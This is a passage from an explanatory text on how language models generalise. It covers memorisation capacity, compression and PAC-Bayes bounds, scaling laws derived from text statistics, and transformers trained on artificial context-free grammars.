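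The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also only a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may miss more efficient ways to store data. The only certain upper bound is the size of the parameters themselves. At 16 bits each, 28 million parameters occupy 448 million bits, which is still less than half the size of the corpus. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels and much smaller transformers, so a capacity estimate from one kind of model and data is a rough guide for another.

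Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised more as the training data grew, until they reached their capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, the loss on new text began to fall. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

Another test for copying was to give models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and check whether their most probable continuation matched the rest. Models with very small training sets always reproduced the passage. Models with large training sets sometimes did, but they completed passages they had never seen about as often. A model can therefore complete a training passage correctly just because the passage is predictable, like a story that begins "once upon a".

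Another test used the loss on a passage to guess whether the passage had been in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means no mistakes, the test scored 0.98 on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 1.5 million sequences, but only 0.53 on one trained on 13.6 million, or 0.11 sequences per parameter. TinyStories would fill about 7 million sequences of this length, or 0.26 per parameter for the 28-million-parameter model. If the pattern carries over to simpler text, the test would do little better than random guessing on an average training story for that model, although it might still detect a story that occurs many times.

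### Deriving a compression bound

A compression bound limits the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss. If a model has a short description, its low training loss cannot be due to chance, because there are too few short descriptions for one of them to match the accidental patterns in a large dataset.

Suppose that someone chooses a model $h$ before seeing any data, and then measures its average loss $\hat R(h)$ on $n$ independent examples. If the loss on each example lies in an interval of length $\Delta$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the sample makes the model look better than its expected loss $R(h)$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

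$$\Pr\left[R(h) - \hat R(h) \ge \varepsilon\right] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}.$$

Training violates the assumption that the model was chosen without using the data. The more candidate models there are, the more likely one is to look good by luck. Similarly, if a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, at least one will probably get ten heads.

We can correct for this by counting the candidates. There are $2^C$ strings of $C$ bits, so at most $2^C$ models have a description of that length. The probability that the sample is misleading by $\varepsilon$ for at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, $2^C e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

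$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for all the candidates at once, including the one training selects. The parameter count enters only through the description length $C$, which can be the size of a compressed file. The method of description has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise one could assign the code "0" to the trained model and claim a description length of one bit.

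A more general version gives each model a weight $P(h)$, again before seeing the data, with weights that sum to at most one. The term $C \ln 2$ then becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, so models with a high weight get a tighter guarantee. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a distribution $Q$ over models and replace the term with the divergence $D(Q\|P)$. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), the intuition behind both versions is that errors on new data should be smaller when a learner can fit the data with a hypothesis that had a high weight from the start.

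Language models need one adjustment, because the loss has no upper limit if a model can give the correct token a probability near zero. The usual solution is prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution:

$$p_h(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x) + \frac{\alpha}{V}, \qquad \Delta = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 10,000, the loss range $\Delta$ is about 16.5 bits. The mixture raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits.

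Take a model with 10 million parameters at 4 bits each and a training text of 500 million tokens. If each token counts as one example, then $C = 40$ million and

$$16.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{40{,}000{,}000 \times 0.693}{2 \times 500{,}000{,}000}} \approx 2.7 \text{ bits.}$$

The $\delta$ term is negligible here, even for a failure probability of one in a million. If the smoothed model has a training loss of 2.2 bits, its expected loss is at most 4.9 bits, far below the 13.3 bits for uniform guessing. The bound is loose, since the real gap between training and expected loss is probably a small fraction of a bit, but it is non-vacuous, meaning that it is better than the loss from guessing.

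By contrast, a model that stored the whole corpus would need a description of about 1 billion bits. The same formula gives it a gap of 13.7 bits, so the guarantee is vacuous even with a training loss of zero. A compression bound can therefore separate memorisation from generalisation, which Rademacher complexity cannot do.

### Why tokens need a martingale

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and the tokens of a story are not independent. If the first sentence is about Jack, "Jack" is much more likely in the second. Whole stories are closer to independent, but there are only about 2 million of them. With $n = 2$ million, the gap in the worked example rises to 43 bits. To get a useful guarantee, we would have to compress the model to about a quarter of a bit per parameter.

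*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds, computed over whole documents. The models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

In a follow-up, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as an example. For the token at position $i$, consider the difference

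$$Z_i = \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\middle|\, x_{<i}\right] - \left(-\log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

The first term is the model's expected loss if the source of the text drew the next token again after the same preceding tokens $x_{<i}$. The second is the loss on the token that actually came next. The average of $Z_i$ is zero whatever the preceding tokens are, so the running total of these differences is a martingale, even though each difference can depend on earlier tokens. Azuma's inequality gives martingales the same kind of exponential bound that Hoeffding's gives independent examples. The rest of the derivation still holds, with $n$ equal to the number of tokens.

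The bound limits the average loss when the next word of a training story is drawn again, but not the loss on a story with a new beginning. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a demanding test, because many different words can follow most contexts and a model that only repeated the word it had seen would do badly. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of this quantity had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is reassuring, but it comes from only a few models and does not extend the mathematical guarantee to new contexts.

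### Bounds for real language models

Lotfi and colleagues applied their bound to public models after rounding the parameters to a few bits each. They evaluated GPT-2 on a web corpus of 9 billion tokens and Meta's LLaMA2 models on a corpus of 1.2 trillion.

| Model | Upper bound on loss (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
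| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether a bound of 7.61 bits could reflect only word frequencies and common pairs by computing the same bound for Markov chains, which are tables that predict the next token from the last $k$ tokens. The best table used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four tokens, the bound rose to 22.4 bits because the table became much larger. GPT-2's bound fell from 11.1 bits with one token of context to 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. The guarantee therefore covers longer-range patterns that only a very large table could store.

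They also trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random, then rounded the models' parameters more and more coarsely. Accuracy on the random sequences collapsed after much less rounding. This fits the approach's assumption that rules take up less room in a network than arbitrary facts.

Within each family, however, the bound gets worse as the model grows, even though larger models predict text better, because the compressed file grows while the corpus stays the same size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, with about 20 tokens per parameter. It also uses a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. Let $c$ be the description length per training token, in nats. The earlier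 bound grows with $\sqrt{c}$ times the loss range, while the main terms of the new one are $c \ln V$ and a smoothing term of $\sqrt{2c}$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, the full bound allows a gap of about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. In the worked example with 10 million parameters, the two main terms add up to 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, compared with 2.7 bits from the simpler bound.

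Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia models from 70 million parameters upwards. Both the bound and the actual loss improved with model size. In larger models, the loss also varied less and rounding did less damage.

They also estimated a model's information content without using its file. The estimate is based on a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one piece at a time, using the current model to encode it, and both then train their models on that piece. By the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. If the receiver had started with the trained model, sending the text would have taken only the final loss in bits per token. The difference between the two totals is the area between the training curve and its final level. It is therefore an estimate of the most information the model can contain, however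 many parameters it has. If the loss during a single pass through 500 million tokens averaged 0.3 bits per token above its final value, the limit would be 150 million bits.

For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of model size. File size gave tighter bounds at the sizes tested, but the fitted curves cross at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

### What do such bounds explain?

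*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) challenges the large class of generalisation guarantees based on uniform convergence. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, training and test error are close for every model in some set. The paper gives examples in which these guarantees fail even when the set includes only models that gradient descent produces. All the classifiers in the set have a test error below a small $\varepsilon$, but a two-sided uniform bound allows a gap of more than $1-\varepsilon$ between training and test error.

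The construction works because a classifier that is right on almost all new data can be wrong on every example of another, equally typical training set. A uniform bound has to cover every pairing of classifier and training set, including this one, even though training on that set would never produce that classifier. The worst pairing therefore determines the guarantee for all of them.

The compression bound is one-sided and gives each model its own allowance, so the objection does not invalidate a bound computed for a particular model, such as GPT-2's 7.61 bits. But the objection is a reason to doubt that better bounds of this type will always close the gap to the real test loss. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, also limits the objection, noting that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight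 decay.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, responds to the random-label experiments and argues that they never required a new theory. In his view the mistake was to assume that a learner must have a restricted set of functions in order to generalise. A soft preference for simple functions is enough. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that increases with the power of $x$:

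$$\mathcal L(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad f(x,w) = \sum_j w_j x^j, \quad \gamma > 1.$$

If the data lie on a line, the simplest solution is close to a line. If they are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers to fit the noise. It can therefore fit both structured data and noise, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did, yet few people find polynomials mysterious. Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds account for both cases, because the solution for noise needs a longer description.

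Wilson is right that fitting random labels is compatible with generalisation and with decades-old theory. His polynomial example is less informative about transformers, because its loss includes an explicit penalty that favours simple solutions, whereas the loss of a TinyStories model has no penalty on description length. A bound can explain why a trained model generalises by showing that it has a short description, but not why training found such a model. The bound would be just as valid if the model had been found by accident. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own estimate, which they derive from the training curve without explaining the curve's shape.

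One possible explanation is that simple solutions occupy most of the parameter space. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random parameters until they found a network with low training loss. These networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, which suggests that the preference for simple solutions need not come from the training method.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, measured a preference for simple functions in networks that compute functions of a few true-or-false inputs. With random parameters, the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Starting from parameters with a larger spread weakened this preference, and the trained networks generalised poorly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and test accuracy, because Mingard changed the preference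 and observed the effect. Description length is one measure of simplicity, and the local learning coefficient, which comes from the geometry of the loss, is another. Drawing random parameters would not work as a test for a transformer trained on stories, because practically none of the draws would produce English.

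## Predicting a model's learning curve from the statistics of its text

A compression bound limits the loss of an already trained model, but we can't use it to predict how much the loss would fall with ten times as much text. Researchers usually find this out by training a series of models and plotting a learning curve, the test loss against the amount of training data. For language models, the part of the loss above some floor tends to shrink in proportion to $P^{-\alpha}$, where $P$ is the number of training tokens. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent $\alpha$ for TinyStories and WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles) from two properties of the text, and compare it with real learning curves.

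Their explanation is that a model trained on little text can use only the last few tokens, and that more text lets it use tokens further back. They call the greatest usable distance the prediction horizon. The idea grew out of earlier work on the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars.

### Two properties of a text

In "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", the word "hungry" is seven tokens before the missing word. A model with a horizon of two tokens has to predict the missing word from "looking for" alone.

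Let $H_n$ be the entropy of the next token for a predictor that has the $n$ preceding tokens and knows the exact statistics of the language. Extra context cannot raise this entropy. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it falls as a power law,

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma},$$

where $H_\infty$ is the entropy that remains however long the context is. For TinyStories $\gamma$ is about 0.325, so each doubling of the context removes about 20% of the excess over $H_\infty$. Power laws of this kind have a long history. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), Hilberg proposed one in 1990 after reanalysing Claude Shannon's data, in a form that implied $H_\infty = 0$, while later versions allow a positive limit. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) obtains a power law from a theory of random grammars and uses it to describe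 how the loss of large language models falls with context length.

The other property is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For two tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$,

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = \Pr(\mu \text{ is followed } n \text{ places later by } \nu) - \Pr(\mu)\Pr(\nu)$$

is the amount by which the pair is more common at distance $n$ than chance would make it. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens gives a table of 67 million such numbers for every distance. Cagnetta and colleagues summarise each table by its largest singular value, $\|C(n)\|$, which measures the strongest association between one weighted group of tokens and another group $n$ places later. One group might consist mostly of names and the other of pronouns, for example. This value falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. For TinyStories $\beta$ is about 0.88, so doubling the distance leaves 54% of the correlation.

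### From sampling noise to a learning curve

A real correlation in a language can be undetectable in a small sample. Suppose two words each make up 1% of a text. If they were unrelated, they would occur together at a given distance 0.01% of the time, but the true figure is 0.02%, so the signal is 0.01 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs of positions, the sampling error is about 0.014 percentage points, which hides the signal, but with a million pairs the error is ten times smaller and the signal is easy to detect.

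In general the error shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$, so correlations at distance $n$ become visible once $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds a constant times $P^{-1/2}$. Solving for $n$ gives the horizon:

$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

A model that made perfect use of all the tokens inside its horizon, and no use of those beyond it, would have a loss of $H_{n^*(P)}$. Substituting the horizon into the power law for the entropy gives

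$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto n^*(P)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Real models also need data to learn how to use the tokens inside the horizon. The token $n$ places back can lower the loss by $H_{n-1} - H_n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\gamma-1}$. It becomes useful when $P$ passes a threshold proportional to $n^{2\beta}$, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the share of its benefit that the model still misses then shrinks as $(n^{2\beta}/P)^\delta$. Adding up the missed benefits gives

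$$\sum_{n \le n^*(P)} n^{-\gamma-1}\left(\frac{n^{2\beta}}{P}\right)^{\delta} \propto \begin{cases} P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} & \text{if } \delta > \gamma/(2\beta), \\ P^{-\delta} & \text{if } \delta < \gamma/(2\beta). \end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ is large, nearly all the missed benefit comes from tokens close to the horizon, and the sum shrinks at the same rate as the entropy term. If $\delta$ is small, the model has a long horizon but is slow to learn to use the context within it, and this slower learning determines the curve. The prediction $\alpha = \gamma/(2\beta)$ therefore holds only if learning inside the horizon is fast. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this condition to fail for shallow networks and for tables of word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with $n$. They leave open why gradient descent should meet the condition in a deep transformer.

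With the TinyStories exponents, doubling the horizon takes $2^{2\beta}$, or about 3.4, times as much text. Halving the excess loss requires a horizon about 8.4 times as long, and therefore about 42 times as much text. For WikiText, doubling the horizon takes 3.7 times as much text, and halving the excess loss takes about 136 times as much.

### The predictions and the trained models

Most of the transformers in the experiments had 12 blocks and 98 million parameters, but some runs on WikiText used up to 600 million. Cagnetta and colleagues wanted the data to be the only limit on the loss, so they trained a separate model for each dataset size, tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the data, and checked that larger models did no better.

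They measured $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens in the training text. Counting does not work for $\gamma$ because most sequences of 16 tokens never occur twice, so they used the n-gram loss $L_n$, the average loss of a trained model at positions with $n$ preceding tokens. This loss cannot fall below $H_n$, and for short contexts it barely changed when they added more data, which suggests that it was close to $H_n$.

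| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted $\alpha = \gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 (0.172–0.198) | 0.141 (0.116–0.166) |
| Measured $\alpha$, first 5 dataset sizes | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured $\alpha$, longest fit | 0.149–0.175 (12 sizes) | 0.147–0.161 (8 sizes) |

The predictions don't use any fits to the learning curves, so their agreement with the measurements over the first five sizes is impressive. For TinyStories, the agreement weakens as the fit includes more sizes, because the measured exponent gradually falls. With 12 sizes, its range only just overlaps the predicted range. The two texts' measured ranges also overlap each other in the fits that include the most sizes, so the evidence that the exponent depends on the text comes mostly from fits with fewer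 sizes.

For WikiText, the measured values match the prediction throughout, but the prediction is imprecise. Even within one standard error, it allows anything from about 65 to 390 times as much data to halve the excess loss. Correlations in WikiText also follow one power law at short distances and another at longer distances, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance one. Their central estimate of $\gamma$ for WikiText is based on just three context lengths.

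### Putting many curves on top of each other

A single slope is a weak test, because many mechanisms could produce a number near 0.185. The horizon theory also makes a prediction about the separate learning curves for each context length. If it is right, they all have the same shape:

$$L_n(P) \approx n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\!\left(\frac{P}{n^{2\beta}}\right),$$

with one function $\ell$ for every $n$. The curve for a context of 16 tokens should be the curve for 8 tokens, shifted to 3.4 times as much data and lowered by 20%. After rescaling both axes accordingly, all the curves should lie on top of each other, which physicists call a collapse. This is stricter than matching a slope, because every curve has to bend in the right place. It also tests $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, whereas errors in the two exponents could cancel in the ratio $\gamma/(2\beta)$.

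The curves of the GPT-2-type models collapse on both texts and with two ways of encoding position. When Cagnetta and colleagues moved $\beta$ outside its range of error, the fit became visibly worse. The fit was less sensitive to $\gamma$, especially on WikiText, so the collapse supports the estimate of $\beta$ more strongly than that of $\gamma$. They judged the quality of the collapse by eye, without a numerical score.

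Llama-type models, a more recent transformer design, are an exception. On TinyStories, their curves collapse best with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7, below the 0.88 obtained by counting. If the smaller value governed the horizon, the predicted exponent would be about 0.25, but these models' overall learning curve still fits 0.185. A single $\beta$ does not explain both results. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the cause is either the architecture or the limited range of the data, but leave the question open. For now, the claim that the text's statistics alone determine the curves is better supported for the overall exponent than for the horizon.

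### What the agreement depends on

The prediction is not wholly independent of the learning curves it is supposed to explain, because $\gamma$ is also measured from trained models. Although $\gamma$ describes how one well-trained model's loss varies with context length and $\alpha$ describes how average loss varies with the amount of training data, a general weakness in how transformers use distant tokens would distort both. Three versions of the architecture gave similar values of $\gamma$, so the value is unlikely to reflect a quirk of one design, but all three could share a weakness.

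The floor $H_\infty$ is a more serious complication. In the theory, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe the excess over this floor, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both exponents to the loss itself without subtracting it. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of the whole loss is

$$-\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln P} = \alpha\,\frac{L - H_\infty}{L}.$$

If half of the loss is irreducible, a true exponent of 0.4 appears as a slope of 0.2. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found an effect of this size in the Pythia models, where leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit nearly halved the exponent for model size.

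The omission also lowers $\gamma$ by a similar factor, because the theory equates the loss at dataset size $P$ with the entropy at the horizon $n^*(P)$. The predicted and measured exponents could therefore agree even though both are too low. Agreement would still support the horizon as a mechanism, but if the true exponent were twice as large, halving the excess loss on TinyStories would take about 6.5 times as much text instead of 42 times.

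The same problem affects the test of fast learning inside the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the part of each learning curve well beyond its data threshold as a decay towards a floor. The exponents $\delta_n$ were all above $\gamma/(2\beta)$, as the theory requires. However, they subtracted a floor only when estimating $\delta_n$, not $\gamma$, so the real margin may be smaller than it looks.

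These results cover only short distances, since even the largest datasets gave a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. If 500 million tokens of text give a horizon of 30 tokens, then with the same $\beta$, a horizon of 100,000 tokens, which is within the context length of current large models, would take about 800 trillion. Large models train on far less. If they can still use text that far back, either correlations fade more slowly at long distances or the models can learn to use distant text without first detecting correlations at each distance separately, for example by learning a general rule for copying from earlier text.

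### Power laws from data that have none

Barkeshli and colleagues show that a learning curve can follow a power law without the power laws in the text that the horizon theory relies on. They trained a two-block transformer to predict the next node in random walks on a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed edges. Each step of a walk goes to a random neighbour of the current node. All nodes are about equally common, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially, which is faster than any power law. The excess loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, and a power law fitted the curves far better than an exponential.

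A growing horizon cannot explain this result, because only the current node affects the next one, so one token of context is enough from the start. The model has to learn a large table of transition probabilities. A program that counted transitions would have an excess loss proportional to $1/P$, an exponent of 1, so the transformers learned more slowly than this program would.

In the horizon theory, this is learning inside the horizon, with $\delta$ around 0.75, which would be fast enough for the horizon to determine the curve on ordinary text. The two accounts are therefore compatible in principle, because either process can produce a power law and the slower one determines the curve.

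Another experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the horizon theory. They used the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in a large collection of web pages to generate artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before. Transformers trained on this text had a data exponent of about 0.55, compared with 0.36 to 0.51 on the original web text, depending on the set-up. If the slow growth of the horizon were what limits models on real text, removing all dependence beyond one token should have raised the exponent much more.

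The comparison is not conclusive. Barkeshli and colleagues used contexts of only 50 to 100 tokens, and they warn that their exponents depend on the range of data included in the fit. They also trained each model in a single pass, so models trained on more data also trained for more steps.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that when each training step uses new text, the apparent effect of more data is really the effect of more steps. It proposes that loss falls with training time at much the same rate for all language models, with an exponent near 1/3, and cites in support two estimates of the data exponent from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, 0.28 and 0.37. Cagnetta and colleagues allowed 8 or more passes through the data and chose the number that gave the lowest loss, so a shortage of steps is a less likely explanation for their curves. Training models to their lowest loss on artificial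 texts with different values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would test the two theories directly. The exponent should change with the text if the horizon matters and stay near 1/3 if it does not.

### Theories with fixed features

Most earlier mathematical theories of learning curves describe kernel methods. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of features, $f(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x)$, in which training adjusts the weights $w_k$ but never the features $\phi_k$. Keeping the features fixed makes the learning curve much easier to calculate. Suppose the $k$-th feature accounts for a share of the target proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and $P$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $P$ weights. The remaining error is then the sum of the shares of the later features, which is proportional to $P^{-a}$.

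In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney and colleagues, 2022), random features similarly turn a power law in the statistics of the data into a power law in the test loss. The loss stops improving where the power law in the data ends. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) applies the fixed-feature approach to predicting a token from the one before it.

A transformer's features change during training, and this can affect the exponent. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) compared a theory of random features with real networks. The theory described networks whose features stayed fixed, but networks that learned features had substantially different exponents and improved faster. According to *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), a theoretical study with experiments on deep networks, feature learning can improve the exponent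 on tasks that are hard for the initial features but doesn't change it on easy ones. Predicting a word from distant context is probably hard in this sense, but nobody has established this for TinyStories.

Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, extends the kernel approach to transformers with many blocks and illustrates it with GPT-2 models trained on TinyStories. The upper bound he proves on the excess error falls exponentially with computation $C$ at first, and then as $C^{-1/6}$. This does not confirm the horizon theory's exponent of 0.185, although 1/6 is close to it, because Yang's exponent refers to computation instead of data, and to squared error instead of log-probability. His proof also assumes that the features hardly change, so it leaves out the process that lets a deep network combine many tokens of context.

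### Smooth curves and particular abilities

Even a learner that only memorises can have a power-law learning curve. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* mentions a 2021 theory by Hutter in which the learner stores what it has seen, and power-law frequencies in the data are enough to produce the curve. In a simple version, the $k$-th item in a list occurs with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. After $P$ examples, the learner has probably seen the items with a frequency above $1/P$, which are roughly the first $P^{1/(1+a)}$. It fails on the rest, which make up a share of new examples proportional to $P^{-a/(1+a)}$. The shape of a learning curve therefore does not show whether a model has learned rules or memorised cases.

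The predicted learning curve also doesn't show when a particular ability appears. Suppose that predicting one token in 10,000 requires working out that Lily will ask for the cat because she can't have the dog. If a model suddenly learns to do this, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 bits to 0, its average loss falls by 0.0003 bits, which is too little to notice on the curve. Other theories connect smooth curves with sudden abilities by treating the loss as a sum over many separate skills.

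The horizon theory does predict that models should learn to use nearby tokens before distant ones. This suggests that each ability needs a minimum amount of data, since a model cannot choose between a cat and a dog if the sentence that mentions them is beyond its horizon. The formula gives only the rate at which the horizon grows, so the minimum has to be measured on trained models. It may also not be strict, because Cagnetta and colleagues point out that on some artificial grammars, convolutional networks, which apply the same filter at every position, learn from less data than the argument about pairs of tokens would suggest.

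## Learning artificial grammars whose rules are known

The horizon theory starts from measured correlations between words but does not explain them. Some of these correlations arise because phrases contain smaller phrases, so two closely related words can be far apart. Researchers can write artificial languages in which this nesting is the only structure. They know the hidden tree behind every training sentence and can look for it inside a trained network. For some of these languages, they can also calculate how many examples a network needs to learn the rules.

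### A small grammar and its trees

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for replacing symbols. This one has four lines:

- S → NP VP
- NP → the N, or the N that VP
- N → dog, or cat
- VP → sleeps, or sees NP

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, N for a noun and VP for a verb phrase. A program starts with S and keeps replacing symbols until only words are left. The grammar is context-free because a rule applies to a symbol whatever its neighbours are. One possible result is "the dog that sees the cat sleeps", with this tree:

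```
S
├─ NP
│  ├─ the
│  ├─ N ── dog
│  ├─ that
│  └─ VP
│     ├─ sees
│     └─ NP
│        ├─ the
│        └─ N ── cat
└─ VP ── sleeps
```

The subject of "sleeps" is the dog, so "the cat sleeps" does not form a unit in the tree, even though its words are adjacent. A noun phrase can contain a verb phrase, which can contain another noun phrase, so these few rules generate infinitely many sentences. If the program picks each replacement with a fixed probability, the rules and those probabilities determine the true probability of every next word.

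### Transformers trained on hard grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-type models on strings from such grammars. English grammar was too easy for their purpose. They derived 156 rules from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists parsed by hand, and used them to generate strings of word classes such as "plural noun". A model with only 135,000 parameters wrote grammatical strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million did so 99% of the time.

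They therefore designed grammars in which a short stretch of text reveals little about its structure. The hardest grammar in the main group has only three different tokens, with five levels of three symbols each above them and a root at the top. Each symbol has three or four rules, and each rule produces two or three symbols of the next level down. A typical string has about 250 tokens. The grammar generates some $10^{80}$ strings, but a random sequence of the same length has almost no chance of being one of them.

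The standard model had 12 blocks and 86 million parameters, and was trained on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated text. Allen-Zhu and Li then had it generate strings from scratch or complete the first 50 tokens of a new string, and a program checked the results against the rules. On most grammars, the models' output nearly always followed the rules. On the hardest one, the outcome depended on how the model encoded position. The original GPT-2 design numbers positions from the start of the text, and its next-token probabilities had a divergence of 0.0046 from the true ones. The divergence was 0.0004 for a version that encodes the distance between tokens. Even a version whose attention heads always averaged over a fixed number of preceding tokens did better than the original, at 0.0011.

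In another experiment, each token of an easier grammar stood for a set of words, as "noun" stands for many nouns. With 300 words and no overlap between the sets, the main designs wrote grammatical strings at least 98% of the time. With 90 words and overlapping sets, the original GPT-2 design fell to 70–75%, while the distance-based one stayed above 91%.

Memorisation cannot explain these results. A string from the hardest grammar contains about 268 bits of information. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, the model could store about 1.2 million strings, but its training text contained roughly 20 million. The test strings were also new, although they came from the same grammar as the training strings. The models handled errors poorly. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly changed some of the tokens in an opening, a model trained on clean text gave a valid continuation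 of the original opening only about 30% of the time. After training on text in which a tenth of the strings contained errors, the figure rose to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Looking for the tree inside the network

The training text contains no trees, so Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to test whether the network reconstructs them. A linear probe is a simple function, trained separately to extract a piece of information from a network's vectors. Here the probes were trained to predict the symbol above each token at every level of the tree. The table gives their accuracy on the hardest grammar, using vectors from the last layer.

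| Level of the tree | Original GPT-2 design | Distance-based design | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the tokens | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Second | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Third | 94% | 95% | 45% |
| Fourth | 88% | 93% | 59% |
| Just below the root | 86% | 94% | 69% |

The last column is important because a probe can predict much from position alone. Training clearly adds information about the tree, especially at the middle levels. Information about the lower levels appears first. In the distance-based model, after 2,500 steps, the probe identified the lowest symbols perfectly but those just below the root with only 71% accuracy.

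The information about a phrase is concentrated at or next to the phrase's last token. This is where a parser that reads from left to right would need it. The standard way to parse a context-free language is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and stores the answers for later use. Let $\mathrm{DP}(i,j,a)$ be 1 if symbol $a$ can generate exactly the tokens from $i+1$ to $j$. For a rule $a \to b\,c$,

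$$\mathrm{DP}(k,j,a) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \mathrm{DP}(k,i,b) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{DP}(i,j,c) = 1 \ \text{ for some } i.$$

In the small grammar, "the dog that sees the cat" is a noun phrase and "sleeps" is a verb phrase, so together they make a sentence. To combine the two entries at position $j$, a transformer has to fetch the one stored at position $i$, where the first phrase ends. Allen-Zhu and Li found attention of this kind after subtracting the average attention at each distance, which they did because many heads mainly attend to tokens at particular distances. In the remaining attention, the last token of a phrase attended most strongly to the ends of the nearest neighbouring phrases.

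The model thus holds the entries that dynamic programming would need and tends to move information along the routes that method requires. This is good evidence about what the network computes, but it is correlational, because Allen-Zhu and Li did not alter the stored symbols to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. They also could not identify one particular algorithm, since a parser could fill in its table in a vast number of orders.

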